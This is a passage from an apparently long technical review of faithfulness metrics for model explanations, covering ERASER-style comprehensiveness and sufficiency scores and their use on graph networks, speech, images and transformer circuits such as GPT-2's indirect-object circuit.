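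Repeated runs and comparison with random deletions can deal with much of the first problem, since they show how often answers change for no particular reason. The point about stored knowledge partly supports deletion tests. If the answer stays the same without the words it supposedly depended on, the claim that it depended on them is wrong, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. However, the test requires an explicit claim about which words were necessary. Madsen and colleagues obtained one by asking for words without which the task would be impossible. An explanation that a reviewer admires the acting more than the plot includes no prediction about any deletion, so a tester who derives one from it is partly testing an interpretation.

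Testing prediction avoids this problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could predict a model's behaviour better with its explanations than without them. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that written explanations contain information about how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence that they show how the model reached a particular answer, because a description of its general tendencies could improve predictions just as much.

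Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

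## How do the scores carry over to graphs, speech and images?

ERASER's formulas need only an input made of parts, a way to remove some of those parts, and a model that gives each class a probability, so researchers have also applied them to molecules, power grids, recordings and pictures. The scores still subtract one probability from another, but it is harder to decide what counts as a part and what to put in its place when it is removed.

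### Graphs and explanation subgraphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network takes in the edges and a list of numbers for each node, called its features, which might encode the type of atom. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, so after three layers a node has information from up to three steps away. The network then classifies single nodes, or pools the numbers from all of them to classify the whole graph. An explanation is usually a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges. Many methods give every node or edge an importance value, and the user decides how many nodes or edges to keep, as with tokens.

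*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) uses both ERASER formulas, replacing the text with the full graph and the rationale with the explanation subgraph. It also keeps ERASER's five cut-offs.

In an invented example, a network decides whether a graph contains a triangle. The graph has five nodes, A to E, and the edges AB, BC, CA, CD and DE. The network's confidence in "triangle" is 0.95.

| Explanation | Confidence without it | Confidence with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
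|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CA | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| AB | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CD, DE | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Removing any one edge breaks the triangle, so the edge AB alone gets the same comprehensiveness score as the whole triangle, and only sufficiency differs between them. The scores also depend on whether nodes or edges are removed. Removing the node C also removes the three edges attached to it, which is more than half of the graph.

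Graph researchers call these quantities fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus. Fidelity-plus is the change in the output when the explanation is removed, and fidelity-minus is the change when only the explanation is kept. As in ERASER, a good explanation scores high on the first and low on the second. But *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) defines both as absolute differences in the probability of the true label, whereas ERASER uses signed differences in the probability of the predicted label. Removing evidence against the answer therefore gives a positive fidelity-plus but a negative comprehensiveness in ERASER. Another version counts only whether the answer is right or wrong. If the graph in the example really has a triangle, the first row then gets a perfect fidelity-plus of 1 and fidelity-minus of 0.

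### Results on graphs

Rathee and colleagues turned ERASER's Movie Reviews into graphs whose node features are GloVe word embeddings. They removed nodes but not features, because readers can't interpret a single number in an embedding. The table shows four of the seven explanation methods on two of the four networks, GCN and GIN. GradCAM combines gradients with the network's hidden values, and GNNExplainer learns which edges and features preserve the prediction.

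| Method | GCN: comprehensiveness | GCN: sufficiency | GIN: comprehensiveness | GIN: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| GradCAM | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNExplainer | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

GNNExplainer, the only one of the four methods designed for graphs, had the worst sufficiency on every network except GIN. But it did much better than gradients on a different test, which replaces the features outside the explanation with values drawn from real data and measures how often the prediction stays the same. With a GCN that classified scientific papers, the prediction stayed the same 71% of the time for GNNExplainer and 15% for gradients. An empty explanation also scored 15%. Rathee and colleagues suspect that the nodes GNNExplainer chooses make sense only together with the features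 it chooses, and the deletion scores test the nodes alone. Rathee and colleagues give no random baseline for the deletion scores, so it is hard to say whether a comprehensiveness of 0.29 is good.

A larger comparison covers twelve methods, eight kinds of network and six artificial data sets. In it, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, average both scores over about 100 thresholds and combine them:

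combined fidelity = 2 × (1 − sufficiency) × comprehensiveness / (1 − sufficiency + comprehensiveness)

In the triangle example, the full triangle gets 0.90. The single edge AB gets 0.18 because one bad score is enough to pull the result down. Networks that classify single nodes are scored on sufficiency alone, because removing the explanation might also remove the node being classified.

By this measure, GCN was the easiest network to explain overall and GIN was the hardest. That ranking compares unnormalised scores across models, so it may partly reflect how the networks respond to missing parts of the input. Another possible reason, according to Longa and colleagues, is that most explanation methods were developed and tested on GCNs.

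In one data set, graphs of one class contain either a house shape or a grid shape, and graphs of the other class contain both. A network can learn to recognise when both shapes are present and predict the other class by default. Explanations that highlighted the expected shapes tended to have high fidelity for the class with both shapes but low fidelity for the default class, presumably because the network was responding to something absent, which no subgraph can show. The harmless comments in WikiAttack raised the same problem for text.

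In another data set, the class depends on whether one, two, or more than two star shapes are attached to a random graph. Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks only the stars, the explanation a person would expect. Every network put every example in the class for three or four stars, even when it had only one star. So the expected explanation was not sufficient for any of these networks, although they classified the full graphs almost perfectly.

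### Fine-tuning on reduced graphs

Bare stars are also unlike anything in the training data. Amara and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for graphs than for other inputs because an edge is either there or not. When they reduced toxic molecules to their explanations, the network's internal values resembled those for non-toxic molecules, even though the fragments were valid parts of toxic ones. Ordinary fidelity scores also gave absurd rankings. On graphs made from handwritten digits, a method that deliberately ranked the relevant edges last scored best by far.

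GInX-Eval adapts the idea of ROAR. It deletes the top-ranked 10% of edges from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the trained network on the reduced graphs, and measures its accuracy, then repeats this for larger shares up to 90%. The GInX score is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means that the deleted edges were informative. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to early losses:

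EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

EdgeRank is 0.40 if accuracy falls by 0.40 in the first step and then stays level, but 0.08 if the same fall happens only in the last step.

Amara and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial graphs where a house or a grid determines the label. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they deleted the irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, accuracy stayed level when they deleted the irrelevant edges first, but dropped sharply when they started with the relevant edges and had deleted a tenth of all edges.

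Gradient methods and occlusion then mostly did worse than random edges, while GNNExplainer was among the better methods. This is nearly the reverse of the result in *BAGEL*, though the data differ. On every data set but one, deleting random edges hurt about as much as deleting the edges known to matter. Amara and colleagues explain that the relevant edges depend on one another, so losing a few of them ruins the pattern. A method that only matches random edges may therefore still be correct, and the test is more convincing against methods that do worse. The test also shares ROAR's main weakness, since the explanations describe the network before fine-tuning. Because it takes so much computation, Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other measures, not for routine use.

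### Networks that explain themselves

Some graph networks are designed to produce a subgraph as an explanation, much like the text models that select a rationale and then predict from it. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested four of these networks on two sets of molecules and two artificial data sets, and compared each explanation with random subgraphs of the same size. It left out two combinations of network and data set in which the network classified badly.

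The explanations beat random subgraphs on fidelity-minus in 11 of the remaining 14, but on fidelity-plus in only 7, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The worst case was a network that classified one artificial data set perfectly. Removing its explanations changed whether the answer was right in 1% of cases, compared with 50% for random subgraphs. Christiansen and colleagues write that the networks are better at finding necessary subgraphs than sufficient ones, but by their own definitions these figures suggest the opposite.

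For one network, all four fidelity values on the other artificial data set were 0.54, for both real and random subgraphs. The network probably gave the same answer for every subgraph, in which case the scores contain no information about the explanations. Christiansen and colleagues suggest a further cause for networks that compare a graph with learned prototypes. Their explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but lose accuracy when translated into nodes and edges.

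There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove that, under ideal conditions, training pushes several of these designs towards the smallest subgraph that still gets the same answer. They then show that such a subgraph can have zero faithfulness. Their measure is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

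Suf = exp(−share of changes outside the explanation that alter the answer)

Nec = 1 − exp(−share of changes to the explanation that alter the answer)

Higher is better for both sufficiency and necessity (Nec), whereas in ERASER lower sufficiency is better. Suppose a network answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and the input is a triangle. The smallest explanation is a single edge. Deleting it leaves two others, so the answer stays "yes", and both Nec and the harmonic mean are 0. ERASER's formulas give this edge a sufficiency of 0, which is ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the worst. Only an explanation that contains every edge can avoid this, and in a large graph such an explanation is uninformative.

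The zero seems harsh, because one edge does prove that the graph has an edge. The same problem arises with a review that says "superb" twice. Azzolin and colleagues make a stronger objection, which is that a single edge is also the smallest explanation for a different network that answers "yes" only if every node has an edge. Someone who sees the highlighted edge cannot tell which rule the network follows. However, they prove that when the label depends only on whether some pattern is present, the smallest explanation settles the answer whatever else the graph contains.

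### When the subgraph is not a power grid

Keeping only the explanation makes no sense in some applications. *PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) simulates failures in four electricity grids. The nodes are points where power enters or leaves the grid, and the edges are lines and transformers. Each example begins with an outage, and the model predicts whether further lines will fail and customers will lose power. The lines that fail later serve as the known explanation.

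On average there are between two and seven failing lines. Fidelity-minus tests the model on these lines alone, but a few disconnected lines don't form a power grid, so Varbella and colleagues used only fidelity-plus, which removes them. They regard the failing lines as necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. A grid with a few lines removed is closer to the training data, because every training example already lacks the lines lost in the first outage.

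Removing the failing lines hardly affected the network's predictions on two of the grids and had a small effect on the British grid. Gradients and integrated gradients had the best fidelity-plus on three grids, yet their explanations contained none of the failing lines. One reason may be that the network can predict a failure from overloaded equipment elsewhere. The results for the largest grid come from only 11 examples, and those for another from 154. Only GSAT, a method that trains the network to limit the information it takes from each edge, did well on both fidelity and agreement with the simulation. Without a measure of sufficiency, Varbella and colleagues cannot tell whether a selection with high fidelity-plus contains most of what the network used or just one indispensable piece.

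### Silencing words in speech

Each number in a digital recording covers only a fraction of a millisecond. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) instead use the sound of each spoken word as the unit. They align the recording with its transcript to find where each word starts and ends, set the sound of one word to zero, and measure how far the class probability falls. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered the probability of the action "increase" by 0.545.

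The test of these values follows ERASER by silencing either the top-ranked words or everything else. The data are English voice commands (FSC), Italian voice commands (ITALIC) and acted English conversations labelled by emotion (IEMOCAP). The baseline gives each word a random importance and averages the results over five rounds.

| Task | Comprehensiveness: method | Comprehensiveness: random | Sufficiency: method | Sufficiency: random |
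|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC, action | 0.619 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.474 |
| FSC, object | 0.623 | 0.246 | 0.083 | 0.444 |
| FSC, location | 0.465 | 0.195 | 0.065 | 0.339 |
| ITALIC, intent | 0.693 | 0.324 | 0.164 | 0.557 |
| IEMOCAP, emotion | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.450 |

The method clearly beats random values on every task, though it has the usual advantage of relying on the same operation as the test. Its lead in sufficiency is smallest on the emotion task, where it keeps less of the prediction than on any other. This would be expected if the model also uses the tone of the whole utterance.

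Pastor and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, also measured the effect of changing pitch, speed, echo and background noise. Added noise lowered the probabilities for the English commands by between 0.35 and 0.69 on average, so these models react strongly to unusual sound. That reaction may also account for some of the effect of silencing a word. The two scores cannot test an explanation that names pitch or speed, because these can be changed but not removed.

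### The smallest sufficient sound

Sound also divides into frequencies. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, search for a sufficient signal, the smallest set of frequencies from which a model still predicts the same class with at least half its original confidence. A sufficient signal is complete if removing it changes the class. These tests resemble ERASER's scores but are pass-or-fail. The search only approximates the smallest set, since finding it exactly would take too long.

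They then ran each signal through other models trained for the same task. In the music task, which had ten genres, another model gave a sufficient signal the same genre only about 26% of the time. For complete signals, the averages were between 37% and 49%. For emotions in speech, the averages for sufficient signals ranged from 11% to 25%. For telling real voices from artificial ones, they ranged from 30% to 83%, depending on the model and the data set.

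Kelly and Chockler conclude that models with similar accuracy use different parts of the sound. They acknowledge that all these signals are strange inputs, so the low agreement could also arise because each model reacts to such inputs in its own way. A recording can also contain several sufficient signals, and they tested only one for each recording and model. A signal that is sufficient for one model may therefore not be what that model relied on in the full recording.

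They found that all three models for detecting artificial voices classified near silence as a real voice. This matters for the method of silencing words, because silence is itself evidence for such a model. Replacing part of a recording with zeros may push the answer towards "real", whichever part the explanation marked as important.

### Why a pixel cannot be deleted

A text with a word removed is still a text, but an image classifier expects a fixed grid of pixels. Removing a pixel would either shift the others or leave a hole that has to be filled with some colour. Black isn't neutral, because it could represent night, a shadow or the background of a digit. Filling the hole with an average colour leaves grey patches with sharp edges. Blurring avoids the edges but keeps some of the information that was supposed to be removed.

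Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, replace pixels with a median value and measure the change in accuracy over a test set instead of the change in confidence. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it stays the same when the model becomes less confident without changing its answer, and it can't be used to score the explanation of a single image.

One image classification study used the scores to evaluate a training method. A network learns to classify images and produces a heatmap for each one. A second network, the critic, tries to recognise the class from the heatmap alone. The first network then trains further, both to classify the images and to help the critic succeed. For two of the data sets, the classifier works with concepts such as the colour of a bird's wing, so the explanations refer to concepts instead of pixels. The scores are on a percentage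 scale.

| Data set | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | Comprehensiveness: with critic | Sufficiency: ordinary | Sufficiency: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | −1.34 | 16.49 | 23.11 | −0.21 |
| ChestMNIST (chest X-rays) | 13.98 | 18.84 | −4.20 | −8.55 |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (concepts) | 59.30 | 63.26 | 21.67 | 7.73 |
| CUB-10 (concepts) | 64.54 | 64.59 | 10.44 | 6.30 |

Both scores improved on all four data sets, though comprehensiveness on CUB-10 hardly changed. Stammer and colleagues conclude that the explanations became more faithful. But as with guided training on text, the new training changed the model as well as the explanations, and the comparison has no random baseline. The digit scores are also open to doubt because most pixels in digit images are black. The median is then probably black too, so replacing a background pixel with it changes nothing. The ordinary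 network's score of −1.34 may mean that its heatmaps were wrong, or that they highlighted background whose emptiness affected the network's prediction.

The critic could also encourage the network to encode the answer in its heatmap, like the selectors that signal an answer through their choice of words. After the training, a simple linear model could identify the digit from the heatmap 99.91% of the time, up from 12.32%. Stammer and colleagues keep training the network on the original task so that it uses what it highlights. The better deletion scores are consistent with the network doing so, but don't prove it.

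They also report a failure that shows the limits of using pixels as units. In one version of the digits, each digit had its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A heatmap cannot show whether a pixel mattered for its colour or its position, and replacing the pixel removes both. With the critic, accuracy fell from 87% to 46%, even though the critic's own images had no link between colour and digit.

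### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers who work with images more often report deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018. The deletion curve follows the class probability as one removes pixels from the most important down, and a small area under it is good. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, and a large area is good. If the steps and the replacement are the same, and c is the confidence on the full image, then

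average comprehensiveness = c − deletion area

average sufficiency = c − insertion area

If a model's confidence is 0.90, the deletion area is 0.30 and the insertion area is 0.70, then comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Confidence is the same for every explanation method tested on one model and one set of images, so the areas and the ERASER scores would rank the methods identically. In practice the rankings can differ, because the deletion and insertion curves cover the whole image in even steps, unlike ERASER's cut-offs.

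Deletion area and comprehensiveness can disagree when used to compare models. A model with a confidence of only 0.55 will tend to have a small deletion area, which looks good, and a low comprehensiveness, which looks bad. The accuracy version used by Stammer and colleagues avoids this problem but depends on each model's initial accuracy.

### A unit and a neutral value

Applying the scores to a new medium requires choosing what units to remove and what to replace them with. The units should be meaningful to the reader of the explanation, and the replacement should not be evidence for any class.

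| Medium | Unit | Usual replacement | Example where the replacement is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Node or edge | Nothing, or an edge weight of zero | The question is whether some node has no edges |
| Speech | Sound of one word | Silence | A detector treats silence as a real voice |
| Other sound | Frequency | Zero | The model looks for missing frequencies |
| Image | Pixel or patch | Median, average colour or blur | Dark background helps to identify a digit |

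One can partly check whether a replacement is neutral by giving the model an input made entirely of it. If a voice detector is 99% sure that pure silence is real, silence is a poor choice for testing its explanations. Similar probabilities for each class are a good sign but not proof, since a grey patch may look like an object when it is part of a photograph. The power grid has no neutral replacement, because the remaining lines need a working grid around them.

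## Are the same tests used on the inner parts of a network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use very similar tests, but they remove parts of the network instead of parts of the input. The field tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. A typical result is a circuit, a small set of attention heads, neurons or learned features that supposedly carries out a particular task.

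If M is the whole network, C the circuit, M \ C the network without the circuit, and F the performance on the task, then the counterparts of ERASER's scores are

sufficiency = F(M) − F(C)

comprehensiveness = F(M) − F(M \ C)

A good circuit has low sufficiency, because it performs almost as well alone as the whole network, and high comprehensiveness, because the network fails without it. Unlike a rationale, which explains one output, a circuit explains a behaviour over many inputs, so F is usually an average across them.

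### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, continues a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

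Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that mention three different names. The average preserves the information that a name comes next, but not which one. Replacing the outputs with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's usual output. The test left the rest of the network running, including the layers between the attention layers, which the model needed to do the task.

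### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness, one of Wang and colleagues' three criteria for a circuit, requires a small difference between the full model's score, F(M), and the circuit's score, F(C). This difference, |F(M) − F(C)|, is the sufficiency score above without its sign. It was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

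A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a network has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and needs only one of them. C₁ alone performs as well as the whole network, just as one "superb" is enough in a review that says it twice. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the network stay similar when both lose the same components. For every subset K of the circuit,

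|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small

In the example, removing all of C₁ leaves the circuit empty, while the network still works because of C₂. When K is the entire circuit, completeness requires the network without the circuit to perform no better than the empty circuit. This is close to what comprehensiveness tests, but completeness is stricter because it also applies to every other subset of the circuit.

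Wang and colleagues found such spares in GPT-2. When they knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the network. But a search for the worst subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

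Minimality requires every component v to matter in at least some situation. For each v there should be a set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

Removing K first can reveal the effect of backup heads. Every component changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right name. It differed from the full model by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they proposed. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore be better. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete, although the search for the worst subsets gave similarly bad results for both circuits.

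### From heads to features

A single head or neuron often has several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few "features" from a large collection. They looked for the features that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and scored circuits by

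faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M \ C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the model's average preference for one verb form over the other and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component at its average value. The ideal faithfulness is 1. The ideal completeness is 0, despite the name, because nothing should work once the circuit is gone.

Suppose the preference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 1.2 without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 2.8/3.5 = 0.80, and completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.20. Faithfulness equals the normalised sufficiency that Carton and colleagues used for human highlights, and 1 − completeness equals their normalised comprehensiveness. Without the limits that Carton and colleagues set, these ratios can go far below 0 or above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer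 Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit, whose logit difference was more than three times the full model's.

Marks and colleagues plotted both scores for circuits of increasing size. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few features eliminated the performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed to have the same effect. The comparison favours features somewhat, because the feature circuits also included "error" terms, which contain whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Removing the error terms from the model's main information channel severely disrupted the model. The circuit that the researchers interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

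The advantage of features over neurons may not hold for every model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the verb test on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B and concludes that small neuron circuits exist too. In image models, however, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds that feature circuits do better than neuron circuits on faithfulness and completeness.

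### Averaging over circuit sizes

A score for one circuit depends on how many components the circuit includes, just as ERASER's scores depend on the cut-off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, deal with this much as AOPC does, by averaging over several sizes. They rank a network's connections by importance, build circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and measure the faithfulness f of each. They use the formula of Marks and colleagues, with a different replacement for the removed parts, and calculate two areas:

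CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. Higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. If a circuit outperforms the full network, CPR rewards it but CMD counts the difference as an error. ERASER faces the same choice over whether a negative sufficiency is better than zero. *MIB* treats the two aims as separate: CPR is for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD is for explaining everything the network does.

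Unlike AOPC, these scores are true areas, so large circuits count for much more. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 at sizes up to 10% of connections and 1 from 20% upwards. Its CMD is about 0.15, which looks good, but a plain average of |1 − f| over the ten sizes would be 0.70. The benchmark's circuit scores only test circuits kept on their own, so they have no counterpart to comprehensiveness.

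The table compares CMD for the name task on GPT-2 with results on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. The second model's score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The methods estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value with either an average or its value on a paired prompt that changes the task.

| Method | CMD on GPT-2 (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
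|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact effects, paired prompt | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, average | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, paired prompt | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Measuring the exact effects gave the best CMD on GPT-2 but did worse than random ranking at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Averages did much worse than paired prompts on CMD but slightly better on the known circuit. The benchmark uses paired prompts to calculate CMD, which favors methods that also use them, just as deletion tests favor LIME. The two columns describe different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the planted-word experiments on text also showed that a good deletion score does not guarantee that a method finds the right parts.

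### How the replacement changes the score

The 87% for the name circuit depends on several choices that could reasonably have been different. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small variations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The score fell when they replaced the other heads' outputs with values from a different sentence instead of averages, and rose when they replaced connections between heads instead of whole heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit replaces connections at specific word positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

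Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.3. Averaging first and then dividing gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 80% and 300%, an average of 190%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides large differences between prompts. In extreme cases, Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

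They argue that the replacement partly determines what task the circuit performs. In a tiny model built by hand to calculate the share of "x" characters so far, one connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential when the value is replaced with zeros, because the positions are lost. Both results are correct, but the two replacements test different things. In the same way, using zeros tests whether the name circuit includes the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while using averages tests the circuit with that already settled.

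The main worry about rules for replacing words was that they produce strange inputs. Replacing values inside a network with zeros causes the same problem, and using values from real inputs instead reduces it. But those values also preserve whatever the inputs have in common, so researchers have to decide what information they want to remove. Replacing "superb" with another adjective raises a similar issue, because the new adjective still describes the acting.

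The choice of replacement values seems to matter more when researchers keep only the circuit than when they remove it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the share of predictions that a circuit preserved on its own varied by thirty percentage points depending on whether the replacements were zeros, averages or values from other inputs. The result of removing the same circuit varied by only seven points. This is plausible, because keeping a small circuit means replacing nearly the whole network. Zeros made the circuit look best, since they also deleted components that opposed the prediction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise found that removing circuits of neurons had about the same effect with zeros as with averages, although averages had a clearly smaller effect in some Llama circuits.

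A rule that gives better scores may not give better circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that using values from other inputs made good scores much easier to get in early experiments, but that using averages led to more complete circuits. Variengien, who co-authored the study of the name circuit, wrote after a stricter test that the explanation was not as good as the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the study's claims.

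### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency by name

The Wang, Marks, Mueller and Miller studies do not cite ERASER, so the similarity between their tests and its scores is not evidence that one came from the other. Mahale's *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does cite ERASER and adapts both of its scores to attention heads. It uses the name task again, with 50 prompts and explanations that cite six heads of GPT-2. Higher is better for both of Mahale's scores, whereas lower is better for sufficiency in ERASER.

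| How the heads were chosen | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect on the answer | 100.0% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| At random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale concludes that the six heads are sufficient but not necessary, because the model has backups. The backups are real, but the scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. Removing six random heads did more damage than removing the chosen six, and the harmonic mean is almost the same for both. The sufficiency score is also the sum of the six heads' separate contributions divided by the full logit difference, not the result of running the model with only those heads. The published averages would give a ratio of about 126%, so the reported 100% probably reflects a cap.

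*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies scores called comprehensiveness and sufficiency to features learned from image models, but credits them to a 2025 paper. Both scores improved as more of the top-ranked features were removed or kept. However, the scores describe a simple classifier trained on the features and do not describe the image models themselves. That classifier only adds up the features, so if removing a feature means setting it to zero, the two scores contain the same information, as they do for words that never interact.

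Random baselines are as useful for circuits as for words. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 story prompts. Removing the circuit typically cut the probability of the model's next word to 12% of its original value. In one example, removing 11 random neurons left it at 99.8%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept only the 67 heads its analysis had identified, which worked no better than keeping 67 random heads or none at all. With 12 more heads, the circuit preserved about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer.

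### Does a circuit explain mistakes?

A circuit can have high average faithfulness but fail to explain the model's errors, because researchers usually choose tasks that the model does well. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026) scored the model's right and wrong answers separately. On the name task, several circuits for GPT-2, including the one by Wang and colleagues, gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. One of these circuits had even been trained to match all of the model's output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit should reproduce the model's errors, though doing so would not prove that the circuit is correct.

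Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a new kind of error. Since the circuit works by detecting which name appears twice, mentioning the right name twice as well should confuse the model. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. This result is evidence for their account of duplicate detection that the faithfulness score cannot provide, although they acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.
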